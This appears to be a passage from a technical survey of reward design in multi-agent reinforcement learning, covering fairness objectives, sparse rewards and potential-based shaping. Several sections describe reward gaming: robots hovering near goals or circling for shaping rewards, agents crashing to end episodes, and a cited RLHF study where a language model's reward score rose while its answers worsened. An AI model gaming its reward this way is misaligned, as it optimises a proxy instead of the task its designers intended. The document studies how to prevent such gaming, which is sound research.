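The experiments used two games about shared resources. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents clean a river. The comparison methods included the same two training algorithms with the plain sum as their objective. In Harvest, the fair versions collected slightly more apples than the plain-sum versions and shared them more equally. In CleanUp, they had a minimal advantage in apples, and the group's earlier, MAPPO-based method for proportional fairness seemed to do better. The shaded ranges in the plots show variation within a stretch of training, not between separate runs, so they don't show whether such small differences are reliable.

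Higher values of α generally made the results more equal, but training became unstable when α was above 1. The agents with the lowest returns then dominated the updates, even when their returns were low because they were exploring badly. Smaller policy updates partly solved the problem.

### Fairness between patients

A fleet's reward can also measure fairness between the people it serves. In *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management*, Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2026) trained five simulated drones to supply up to 50 patients, each classed as Stable, Urgent or Critical. The main parts of the reward were:

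| Event or measure | Reward |
|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 × class weight (1, 2 or 3) × time left / 300, plus 12 |
| Each waiting patient, per step | −0.015, whatever the class |
| Patient's time runs out | −30 for Stable, −37.5 for Urgent, −45 for Critical |
| Similar service rates across classes | 50 × a running fairness score |
| Critical patients served before Stable ones | 50 × the share of pairs in the right order |

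A further reward encouraged faster responses to Critical patients than to Stable ones.

In 100 test episodes, the drones took an average of 70 steps to reach Critical patients, 79 to reach Urgent patients and 93 to reach Stable ones. Late in training, they reached roughly 92% to 98% of patients in every class, including Stable.

Calyam and colleagues report a value of about 1.0 on Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all classes have the same delivery rate. The separate delivery rates are stronger evidence, because the index would still be 0.98 for rates of 60%, 80% and 80%, and it would be 1 if every class had a rate of 10%.

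The experiments do not show how much the fairness terms contributed, because no drones trained without them. The four other learning methods in the comparison, including MAPPO, used the same reward. In a more realistic flight simulation, the delivery rate was only 70%, compared with 64% for a simple rule that sent drones to the nearest patients.

The formula adds the fairness reward at every step, so a fleet could gain reward by prolonging the mission. With a perfect fairness score, it would gain 50 per extra step, more than the roughly 40 it could receive for a prompt delivery to a Critical patient. Over an average mission of 385 steps, the fairness reward would total 19,250. The reported total reward was about 1,800, so the training code probably scales or applies the term differently.

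### An agent that nobody can help

Max-min can give poor guidance when the other agents can't improve the worst-off agent's return. Suppose the third robot in the passage example breaks down before it reaches the entrance. Its return is −5 whatever the others do, so the minimum is also −5 whether or not the other two arrive. The objective then gives them no incentive to finish, just as a completion reward gives none once the fleet can no longer earn it.

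One remedy is leximin, which compares the second-lowest returns if the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on, so the two working robots have a reason to arrive. But leximin still puts any gain for the worst-off agent, however small, above any loss to the others. If the two robots could raise the third's return from −5 to −4.9 by lowering their own from 0 to −4, both max-min and leximin would rank the change as an improvement. Generalised Gini with the weights above would not, because the objective would fall from −2.5 to −3.95.

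A finite α in the α-fair objective also limits how much the working robots must give up, and they can keep learning from their own returns. The broken robot's large weight does no harm if the critic correctly treats that robot's return as fixed. If its estimates of that return are noisy, the weight multiplies the noise, which is consistent with the instability Xu and colleagues saw above α = 1.

### When equal returns are the wrong aim

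Agents may have unequal returns because their situations differ, not because one has exploited another. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence. The table gives the years in prison for the first and second prisoner:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
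|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| First defects | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

If both prisoners cooperate, their sentences differ by five years. If the second prisoner defects instead, the difference shrinks to two years, so a penalty on inequality gives that prisoner an extra reason to defect.

Demir and colleagues instead compare each agent's outcome with that agent's own range of outcomes. On a scale from 0 for an agent's worst result to 1 for its best, both players in the prisoner's dilemma score 0.67 if they cooperate. If only the second defects, the scores are 0 and 1, so defecting now increases the inequality. In games with unequal agents, combining this scale with a weight for each type of agent led to cooperation sooner than existing fairness methods did.

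For longer tasks, the method takes each agent's range from the rewards that agent has received so far in the episode. This could hide a disadvantage, because an agent that has done badly from the start is compared with a low best result.

Fairness can also mean an equal say in what the group does. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) studies groups that repeatedly choose one option from a fixed list, where every agent receives a reward from each choice. The paper's rule gives each of N agents control over 1/N of the selection probability, which the agent must place on its favourite options.

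If the three robots can only take turns or strand the third, and B = 1, the two in front prefer stranding. An equal say would strand the third robot two-thirds of the time and give it an average return of −4, while max-min would never strand it. Caiata and colleagues prove that equal say and outcome-based fairness are incompatible in general, so a designer has to decide which matters more.

### Gaming a fairness score

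Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, scored fairness by dividing the average distance that robots travel by the standard deviation, so similar distances give a high score. Three robots learned to reach three separate goals, with a one-time bonus for each arrival. The full method added a reward for the fairness score at every step and assigned goals during training so as to keep the longest trip short.

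In tests with different team sizes, this made the distances about 21% fairer than assigning goals to minimise total travel, while the robots travelled about 7% further. But one example episode shows a weakness in the score:

| Training method | Fairness score | Goals reached | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | 6.50 | 2 of 3 | 10.81 |
| Shortest total distance | 3.45 | 3 of 3 | 9.36 |
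| Shortest longest trip, with fairness reward | 6.14 | 3 of 3 | 9.82 |

The team that left a goal unreached had the highest fairness score. This was not reward hacking, because the team had not trained on the score. But a team rewarded for the score could exploit the same weakness if a robot with a short trip drove in circles until it had travelled as far as the others. Aloor and colleagues counter this by also rewarding robots for getting closer to their goals and for reaching them, and they report success rates and distances alongside fairness.

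Any score that measures only equality can be raised by making the better-off agents worse off. If the robots' returns change from 0, 0 and −5 to −5, −5 and −5, they become equal even though no robot has gained. Zimmer and colleagues therefore require a fair objective to rise whenever some agents gain and none lose. The generalised Gini objective with positive, strictly decreasing weights and the α-fair objective both meet this condition.

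Even these objectives protect only the returns the designer has defined. If the third robot crashes at step 1, as in the earlier example, its return is −1.1 and, with B = 1, the other two get 0 each. The crash therefore scores higher under max-min than taking turns, where the lowest return is −2, unless the designer also penalises the crashed robot for its remaining steps.

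## Why teams struggle to learn from a rare, large reward

A reward can be highest for the right plan and still give a team almost nothing to learn from. If the three robots in the passage example share only a completion reward, taking turns is their best plan. But untrained robots move more or less at random, and they receive no reward until an episode happens to end with all three at their destinations.

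### The odds of a joint success

Suppose each robot reaches its destination by chance in one episode out of ten, independently of the others. All three then arrive in one episode out of a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Even after 1,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the fleet has never earned the reward. With individual bonuses, a larger fleet sees some reward more often:

| Robots | At least one arrives | All arrive |
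|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |

If three robots each succeed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three succeed together in only 0.1% of attempts. The odds are worse if the robots block each other in a passage. Joint successes increase quickly once the robots start to improve, though. If each robot's success rate doubles to 20%, joint successes become eight times as common.

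Some tasks need only part of the team at once. In the rover task of *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), simulated rovers must observe points of interest, and the team receives its reward only at the end of the episode. The coupling factor is the number of rovers each point requires. If six rovers each have an independent 10% chance of being near a point, the chance of a valid observation is 47% with a coupling factor of 1, 11% with 2 and 1.6% with 3.

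One response is to reward exploration. In *MIR*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained MAPPO teams in small mazes where one agent may have to unlock a door for another. The team earns nothing until every agent has reached the target, then between 1 and 2 depending on its speed. On a 6-by-6 map with two agents, plain MAPPO reached a best average reward of 0.80. Adding NovelD, a bonus for seeing something new, raised this to 1.32, but two older bonuses of the same kind lowered it to about 0.25. Chen and colleagues then raised the NovelD result to 1.97 by also rewarding each agent when a teammate saw something new, as happens when a door opens.

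Another response is to learn from failed episodes. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, gave teams a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state, such as the defeat of all opponents in StarCraft, and 0 otherwise. Their critic estimates how likely an agent's action is to lead to a given future state of the whole team, and it trains on the states the team reached. Agents that lose a battle with two enemies still alive therefore learn how to get that far. In four environments this was the only method that earned any reward, and in a fifth it almost tripled the win rate. The designer doesn't need to add bonuses, but must be able to describe the goal as a state.

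### One payment for every action

When the fleet succeeds, REINFORCE multiplies the update for every action by the same return, apart from discounting. An episode in which three robots arrive at step 30 contains 90 actions. The decisive one may have been a robot's choice to wait at the entrance, but training also makes the other 89 more likely, including any pointless detours. The effects of irrelevant actions average out over many successes, but this takes a very long time when only one episode in a thousand succeeds.

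A rare, large reward also makes returns highly variable. Suppose the completion reward is 1,000 and the fleet receives it once in a thousand episodes. The expected return is 1, with a standard deviation of about 32. About 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no success, so their average return is 0. Most of the other batches contain one success and have an average return of 10.

The critic usually learns by reducing its squared prediction error. If it correctly predicts an average of 1, its squared error is 1 after a failure and almost a million after a success. That one successful episode dominates the update and can push the predictions for ordinary states far too high. The critic's predictions are also used to calculate δ, which scores each action, so the policy learns from wrong scores until the critic recovers.

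### A key that someone has to give up

Teams can also fail on a tiny map with small rewards. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) places two agents on a four-by-four grid with two locked doors and a single key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn 1 more once both doors are open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it for the other to pick up. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it and cannot tell whether the other has held the key and dropped it, so Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift.

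Nine algorithms, each given a memory of earlier observations and trained in ten runs, all ended with a lower rate of joint success than agents that moved at random.

| Algorithm | Main idea | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | Combine the agents' value estimates into one team value | Stopped dropping the key and rarely opened doors |
| MAVEN | Adds more thorough exploration | Stopped dropping the key and rarely opened doors |
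| COMA | Estimates each agent's contribution | Dropped the key occasionally, without joint success |
| MAPPO | Critic sees the whole team | Opened single doors, almost never dropped the key |
| SAF | Agents exchange information | Opened single doors, almost never dropped the key |
| Independent PPO | Each agent learns alone | Opened single doors, with unstable rates of dropping the key |
| Plain policy gradient | Each agent learns alone, without PPO's limit on updates | Some joint success, below random |

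Dropping the key looks like a bad action early in training. An agent that drops it before opening its own door may lose 0.5. An agent that drops it afterwards gains only if its partner already knows how to find the key and use it. This resembles the difficulty in the penalty game, where players avoided the best action because their partners were still playing badly. Here, though, an agent that keeps the key isn't penalized and only misses the later reward.

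Single agents trained with PPO or a plain policy gradient learned to find a key and open a door, so those skills were not the obstacle. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key didn't help. Adding each agent's own last action to its input did help, because the agent could then use its memory to connect a later reward to having dropped the key. With this change, agents trained with a plain policy gradient succeeded together much more often than agents acting at random, but MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed.

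In the later version of the study (2026), Malenfant and Richards found that one past action was enough. Results were worse with two or four, and about as good with eight or sixteen as with one. Shuffling the order of eight past actions reduced joint success almost to zero, so the agents relied on the sequence. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the PPO-based methods failed because PPO limits policy updates, but the cause remains unclear because the agents also differed in their networks and learning rates.

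They also changed the reward for the policy-gradient agents that saw their last action:

- With only the 0.5 for each door, joint success disappeared.
- With only the joint reward, joint success fell sharply but did not disappear.
- With a one-time bonus of 1 for dropping the key after using it, the agents learned faster.
- With a penalty for every step an agent kept the key after using it, the agents avoided the key altogether.

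The individual bonus therefore helped the agents learn the joint task, even though it did not reward sharing. It gave them an incentive to learn to use the key, and a dropped key is useless to an agent that cannot use it. The penalty probably failed because it made using the key risky for an agent that had not yet learned to drop it.

Even the successful agents varied a lot from run to run. Malenfant and Richards trace this to the joint reward, which depends on the other agent's policy and so changes whenever that agent learns. They correct the policy gradient with an estimate of how one agent's learning affects the other's gradient for the joint reward. A simpler version, self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy. It computes an extra gradient from the joint reward alone and divides it by the log-probability of the agent's final action.

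In longer training runs of 26,000 episodes, agents with and without the corrections reached fairly high rates of joint success. Self-correction gave the most stable results, ahead of both the full correction and LOLA, an established method that uses the other agent's policy to anticipate its learning. Self-correction requires knowing which part of the reward is individual and which is joint. Its derivation also assumes that the episode succeeded, so it helps more with stabilising cooperation than with discovering it.

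### Steps that earn nothing

In the key task, the agents' most important action brings no immediate reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) argue in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that such unrewarded steps explain failure better than the overall rarity of rewards does. They define a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions whose removal cuts off every route from the start to the goal. A bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics" if none of these transitions earns more than the usual reward, typically zero. Entering the single-lane passage is such a bottleneck when the robots earn a reward only on arrival.

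Molinghen and Lenaerts used a grid crossed by coloured lasers. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that others can pass, but it dies in a beam of any other colour, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and crossing a laser gives none. They trained VDN, QMIX and the related method QPLEX on a map with four agents and three lasers, along with HAVEN and MASER, two methods designed to find useful subgoals. Neither subgoal method did better than VDN, which earlier work had found unable to complete the map. When they used potential-based shaping to add a reward for crossing a laser, all the methods solved the task.

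The timing of that reward also mattered. On a smaller map with two lasers, VDN learned fastest when the agents received the reward immediately after crossing. Delaying it by one to four steps made the policies worse, and longer delays did more harm. The number of rewarded transitions was the same in every version, so rarity alone can't explain the difference.

Molinghen and Lenaerts give an even simpler counterexample. In a small maze, 3 of 101 possible transitions lead to the goal and earn a reward. Disabling four of the unrewarded transitions makes the reward denser, raising the share of transitions that earn a reward from 3.0% to 3.1%, but it also makes the task harder, as random agents reach the goal less often.

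### Why a step penalty makes a table explore

An agent that keeps a table of action values can take exponentially long to find the goal, and a step penalty can prevent such a long search. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved this in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* and showed that changing the table's starting values also works.

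The method they analysed, Q-learning, updates the table entry Q(s, a) for action a in state s after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006), in *Reward function and initial values*, worked out what this does before the agent has found the goal. Let every entry start at Q₀ and every ordinary step earn r. An agent that never finds the goal would eventually learn the value Q∞ = r/(1 − γ) for every action. The first time it tries an action that leads to an unexplored state, the entry becomes

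Q₀ + α(1 − γ)(Q∞ − Q₀).

The agent mostly picks the action with the highest entry, so its behaviour depends on whether Q₀ is above or below Q∞. The table uses Q₀ = 0, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1.

| Reward for an ordinary step | Q∞ | Entry after one try | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only at the goal) | 0 | 0 | Wanders at random |
| −0.1 | −10 | −0.01 | Prefers actions it has not tried |
| +0.1 | +10 | +0.01 | Repeats actions and moves in circles |

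The penalty works because it makes the starting values too optimistic. With a reward only at the goal, a designer can get the same effect by setting the starting values slightly above zero. In Matignon and colleagues' test, a simulated mouse in a 20-by-20 maze found its cheese sooner this way, although it later took longer routes because it kept exploring. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) similarly concludes that one form of shaping sped up learning because it made the same zero starting values optimistic instead of pessimistic.

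A step penalty also makes the right action easier to distinguish from the wrong one. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* compares rewards on a line of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The smallest difference in value between the best action and the alternative is 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step. Far from the goal, the goal reward is discounted so heavily that a small error in the estimated values can make the wrong direction look better.

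These results help less with teams because the table grows quickly as robots are added. One robot on 100 cells with five actions has 100 states, and the worst-case bound of |A||S|² is 50,000 steps. Three robots under one controller have up to a million joint states and 125 joint actions, which raises the bound to 125 trillion steps. Independent learners need smaller tables, but the value of each robot's actions then changes as the others learn.

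### Making the spike smaller

Designers can reduce the size of a reward spike in several ways, but none makes a first success more likely. Dividing every reward by the same positive number is the safest, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Normalising often also subtracts the average reward. This shifts the reward at every step by a constant, which can favour shorter or longer episodes, as step penalties and alive bonuses do. Many MAPPO implementations instead rescale the values the critic predicts and convert its predictions back to the original scale, leaving the reward unchanged.

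Clipping replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit. If the only reward is a fixed bonus at the goal, clipping has the same effect as dividing the reward. But it can change the best plan when it shrinks some rewards and not others. In the passage example with B = 10, suppose the designer clips each robot's reward at every step to between −1 and 1. The step penalty stays at 0.1, but a robot now receives only 1 on arrival.

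| Treatment | All take turns | Third robot stranded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 13 |
| Divide all rewards by 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Clip to between −1 and 1 | −5.7 | −4.8 |

Clipping is meant to stabilise training, but here it undoes the protection that the larger bonus provided, so the fleet's total reward is higher if it strands the third robot.

The most detailed recent evidence on bounded rewards comes from single-agent training, so it may not apply to teams. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports on language models trained with PPO. A reward model trained on preference data scored each finished response, and the policy received this score at the last word, much like a goal bonus. With unbounded scores, the critic's errors were larger and less stable, and the score kept rising while the responses got worse.

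Fu and colleagues compared several treatments on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, adjusted for response length. A 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
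| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Subtract a reference answer's score, then apply a sigmoid | 70.8% |

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Clipping may have failed because its limits followed the running mean and so rose with the scores.

Bounding helped less with GRPO, a training method that has no critic, which supports the view that bounding helps partly by steadying the critic. The benefit was also less evident on Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not collapse without bounding. But bounding may also have helped by changing the objective. The training reward included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and capping the score gives that penalty more weight. Raising the penalty directly also improved the win rate.

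Bounding can change the best policy even without such a penalty, because it reduces the value of taking risks. Suppose one plan always scores 3, while another scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky plan has the higher average, 5 against 3, but after a sigmoid the safe plan has the higher average, 0.95 against 0.75.

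## Continuous shaping: what it guarantees and where it fails

Unlike rescaling a reward, continuous shaping gives a robot feedback before its first arrival, because it adds a reward at every step. A designer can base that reward on how close the robot is to its destination, or on how much closer it has come since the previous step. This choice determines whether the robot's best plan is to arrive.

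### Closeness and progress

Suppose a robot in the passage example starts ten cells from its destination, with an arrival bonus of 10 and the usual penalty of 0.1 per step. The designer adds a closeness reward of 1 − d/10 for every step before arrival, where d is the remaining distance in cells. A robot that goes straight to its destination arrives at step 10 with a return of 13.5, of which 4.5 comes from closeness. A robot that stops one cell short collects a closeness reward of 0.9 per step for another 40 steps, then arrives at step 50 with a return of 45.5. The robot's best plan is to wait beside the destination until the last moment, which is a positive circuit of the kind Knox and Stone described.

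The hovering stops if the closeness reward continues after arrival, since the robot then earns 1 per step at its destination and 0.9 beside it. But this makes arriving early more valuable, which gives the robots another reason to push ahead of each other. A designer can instead use the negative of the distance as the reward, as in one version of the Connector puzzle. Hovering then loses reward at every step, but so does every other way of staying in the episode, so crashing to end the episode can become attractive.

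Rewarding progress avoids both problems. If the robot receives d(t − 1) − d(t) at each step, the total reward for the trip is 10 however long it takes, and standing still earns nothing. However, the reward must be negative when the robot moves away. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes a well-known failure from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly. Each circle yields a positive total reward if the agent gains more while riding towards the goal than it loses while riding away.

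### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

Ng, Harada and Russell found the general form of a safe progress reward in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. In a three-step episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

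Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For an episode of N steps that ends in state z, the return with shaping is therefore

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(z) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping lowers the return by Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. In a task that never ends, the term γᴺΦ(z) goes to zero as N grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

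This also removes the incentive for the re-entry loop. Suppose the potential is 10 at the robot's destination and 9 in the next cell, with γ = 0.99. Stepping out earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9 − 10 = −1.09, and stepping back in earns 0.99 × 10 − 9 = 0.90. Discounted to the moment the robot steps out, the loop earns −1.09 + 0.99 × 0.90 = −0.199. A robot that stays parked for the same two steps receives −0.1 each time, which also totals −0.199 after discounting. The step back in has a positive reward, as Bahrpeyma points out for loops in general, but the whole loop earns no more than staying parked.

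The factor γ in the formula is easy to leave out. The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals F plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so omitting the factor adds a small reward for being close to the destination. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 9, this extra reward is 0.09 per step for a robot hovering beside its destination, which cancels most of its step penalty of 0.1.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, only rewards of this form (apart from rescaling the original reward) are certain to leave the best policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma cautions that other forms can still be safe in environments with a known structure.

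Shaping can help an agent learn even though it changes no rankings. For an agent that keeps a table of action values, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the table's entries at Φ(s) instead of zero, as long as the agent's choices depend only on the differences between entries. A good potential therefore acts like a good first guess. The ideal potential is the value of the best policy, V*(s). It gives the best action in every state an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. The equivalence doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks such as those MAPPO trains.

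### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof requires Φ(z) to be zero, but many natural potentials are not zero where an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can make an agent prefer the worse of two goals. The better goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the worse goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential zero, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for the better goal and 1,000γ for the worse one, so the agent prefers the worse goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

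The last step should keep its shaping reward, with the final potential set to zero. That shaping reward then equals −Φ(s), where s is the state before the end, and cancels the shaping reward the agent has built up. Dropping the last step's shaping reward, as Grześ had earlier suggested, isn't enough, because the states just before the two goals can have unequal potentials and cause the same error.

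The rule covers every kind of ending, including crashes and time limits. A state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it and have a potential of zero in an episode that ends there. For the robots, negative distance to the destination is a convenient potential because it is already zero on arrival. A robot that is still six cells away at the deadline has a potential of −6, and resetting this to zero gives it a final shaping reward of 6.

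The exception is a time limit that only keeps training episodes short. The update then still includes the critic's estimate of later rewards, so the potential should stay as it is. Shaping lowers the critic's estimate for s′ by Φ(s′), and the term γΦ(s′) in the shaping reward offsets this in the update.

With γ = 1, the final potential could be any value that is the same for every ending. With discounting, a constant final potential C would add γᴺC to the return, an amount that depends on the episode's length N. A positive C would then reward ending the episode early, even by crashing. Zero is the only value that is safe both with and without discounting.

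### Several agents

The proof extends to teams when it is applied to one agent at a time. If the other agents' policies are fixed, potential-based shaping lowers by the same amount the return of every policy the remaining agent could follow, so its best responses don't change. The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same. Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2011 for agents that share one potential function, and Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved it the same year for agents that each have a different one.

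Grześ shows that the final potential matters here too, using a two-step game devised by Boutilier. The first agent's opening move takes the pair to a safe state or a risky one. From the safe state, they earn 9 whatever they do. From the risky state, they earn 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could do better by choosing the safe state. But if the designer gives the end state after a mismatch a potential of 30, then with γ = 1 a mismatch is worth 20, more than any other outcome, and becomes an equilibrium.

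Shaping that preserves equilibria also preserves the bad ones. The safe outcome of 9 remains an equilibrium under any valid shaping, and so does the safe outcome of 2 in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. A state-based potential doesn't affect learning in the penalty game, because the game ends after one joint action and every action receives the same shaping reward of −Φ(s₀).

In games with more steps, shaping can influence which equilibrium the agents reach. In Boutilier's game, the risky state is worth 0 on average while the second agent still acts at random, so the first agent soon prefers the safe route. If the risky state has a potential of 20 and all others have zero, tabular agents learn as if their estimates for the risky state had started at 20. The first agent keeps going there until the estimates fall below 9, and meanwhile the pair can practise matching their actions. They may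 then settle on a reward of 10 instead of 9. A potential of 20 on the safe state would have the opposite effect. The theorem permits both choices, so a designer can't use it to decide which one will help.

Devlin and Kudenko extended their result in 2012 to potentials that change during training. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the shaping reward becomes

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The sum still telescopes because the potential added on arrival in a state is the same one subtracted on departure. In Bahrpeyma's account of the theorem, the potentials must be bounded or the final one fixed (normally at zero), and each must be known when it is used. He adds that if the potentials are calculated from the agent's own value estimates or policy, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner and does not carry over to the original task.

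### The stranding threshold stays at 2

In the passage example, the fleet's total is higher with one robot stranded whenever the arrival bonus B is below 2. Potential-based shaping can't change that threshold. If each robot's potential is the negative of its distance to its destination, all three start ten cells away, and γ = 1, then a robot that arrives receives 10 in shaping rewards. The stranded robot stops at the entrance, six cells from its destination, so it receives 4 on the way there and another 6 at step 50, when its potential is set to zero. Shaping therefore adds 30 to the fleet's total whether or not one robot is stranded.

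| Arrival bonus | Take turns, unshaped | Strand one, unshaped | Take turns, shaped | Strand one, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | −6 | −5 | 24 | 25 |
| B = 2 | −3 | −3 | 27 | 27 |
| B = 10 | 21 | 13 | 51 | 43 |

Individual rewards also still favor rushing. With B = 10, a robot in front now earns 19 by rushing and 17 by taking turns, so it gains 2 by shutting out the third robot.

A designer who forgot to reset the potential at step 50 would prevent stranding under a team reward. The stranded robot would lose its final 6, so the total for stranding with B = 1 would fall from 25 to 19, and taking turns would be better for any positive bonus. The mistake works because it penalizes failing to arrive, but the size of the penalty depends on where the robot stops, and a robot stuck one cell short would lose only 1. A designer who wants such a penalty should add it to the reward explicitly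 and choose its size.

The same limit applies to other flaws in a base reward. If a StarCraft team can repeatedly collect a damage bonus from shields that grow back, adding potential-based shaping doesn't reduce the incentive to do so. Shaping helps only if the designer replaces the flawed bonus with a potential. In Overcooked, for example, the bonus of 5 for picking up a soup could become a potential of 5 for holding one. With γ = 1, a chef would gain 5 by picking up a one-onion soup and lose 5 by handing it in, so the chef would earn no net shaping reward from repeatedly delivering worthless soups.

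### Shaping in trained teams

Experiments show that a good potential can help agents learn a task they otherwise fail to learn. Molinghen and Lenaerts's agents solved the laser map once shaping rewarded them for crossing a beam. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already reported similar results in three simulated tasks with sparse rewards. In one, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks, with a reward for reaching a landmark and a penalty for colliding. Agents learned to cover all the landmarks when shaped with a potential that rose as they approached, but did not learn to cover any when trained on the original rewards alone.

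The potential in that task assigned each agent to its own landmark. Without the assignment, Xiao and colleagues warn, agents could be drawn to different landmarks from one step to the next. By making the assignment, the designers had already solved a large part of the coordination problem. The result shows that shaping can pass such knowledge on to the agents, but not whether they could have worked out the assignment themselves.

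A second version also based the potential on the agents' actions, giving lower values to moves in the wrong direction, and it scored highest in all three tasks. Potentials that depend on actions need an extra correction in the policy update, because the term that shaping subtracts now varies by action. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with a linear critic whose errors are small, the corrected method approaches a policy that is nearly locally optimal under the original reward.

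They also compared shaping with spreading each episode's total reward evenly over its steps. This makes the reward dense without adding any information about which steps mattered, and it scored lowest in all three tasks.

Designing a potential requires knowledge of the task, so some researchers have tried to learn the shaping reward instead. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) gave each of three agents its own small network that produced an extra reward from local observations. The agents again had to cover landmarks, this time three of them in episodes of 25 steps. The extra reward was not potential-based, so it carried no guarantee.

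| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Independent PPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Learned shaping for each agent | −24.20 | 0.89 |

The learned shaping did no better than independent learning without it. Akella concludes that agents need centralised training to coordinate, but MAPPO's high score is weak evidence for this. Its agents covered the fewest landmarks, and the task's own reward (the negative of the distances, minus collision penalties) is never above zero, so a score of 1.92 must include the bonuses Akella wrote by hand for covering landmarks and being near them. MAPPO's agents may have learned to hover near landmarks for the closeness bonus, although Akella interprets their behaviour as a cleverer way of spreading out. The study has one task and three random seeds, too few to establish the "fundamental limitations" in its title.

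*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) had more success by learning from comparisons. It trains a network to give a higher total reward to whichever of two stretches of behaviour scored higher under the original sparse reward. This alternates with training the agents, which use the network's dense reward instead of the original. Abboud and Gal prove that, in a deterministic environment, the Nash equilibria stay the same if, for each agent and any fixed policies of the others, the learned reward ranks all possible stretches exactly as the original does. A trained network only approximates such a ranking, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

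Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on pathfinding in a 20-by-20 grid, where each agent received a new goal after reaching the last one. A route planner marked waypoints on the way to the goal, and an agent received a reward of 0.01 for each step onto a waypoint. To make this reward sparse, they gave agents the accumulated amount only every 20 steps. The table shows the reward collected by the end of training with independent PPO, averaged over ten seeds. The potential-based shaping used the distance to the goal.

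| Agents | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

ARMS collected far more reward than the alternatives, and with 16 agents it kept a large lead when the reward was delayed by 10 or 30 steps. It had no advantage when the reward was not delayed.

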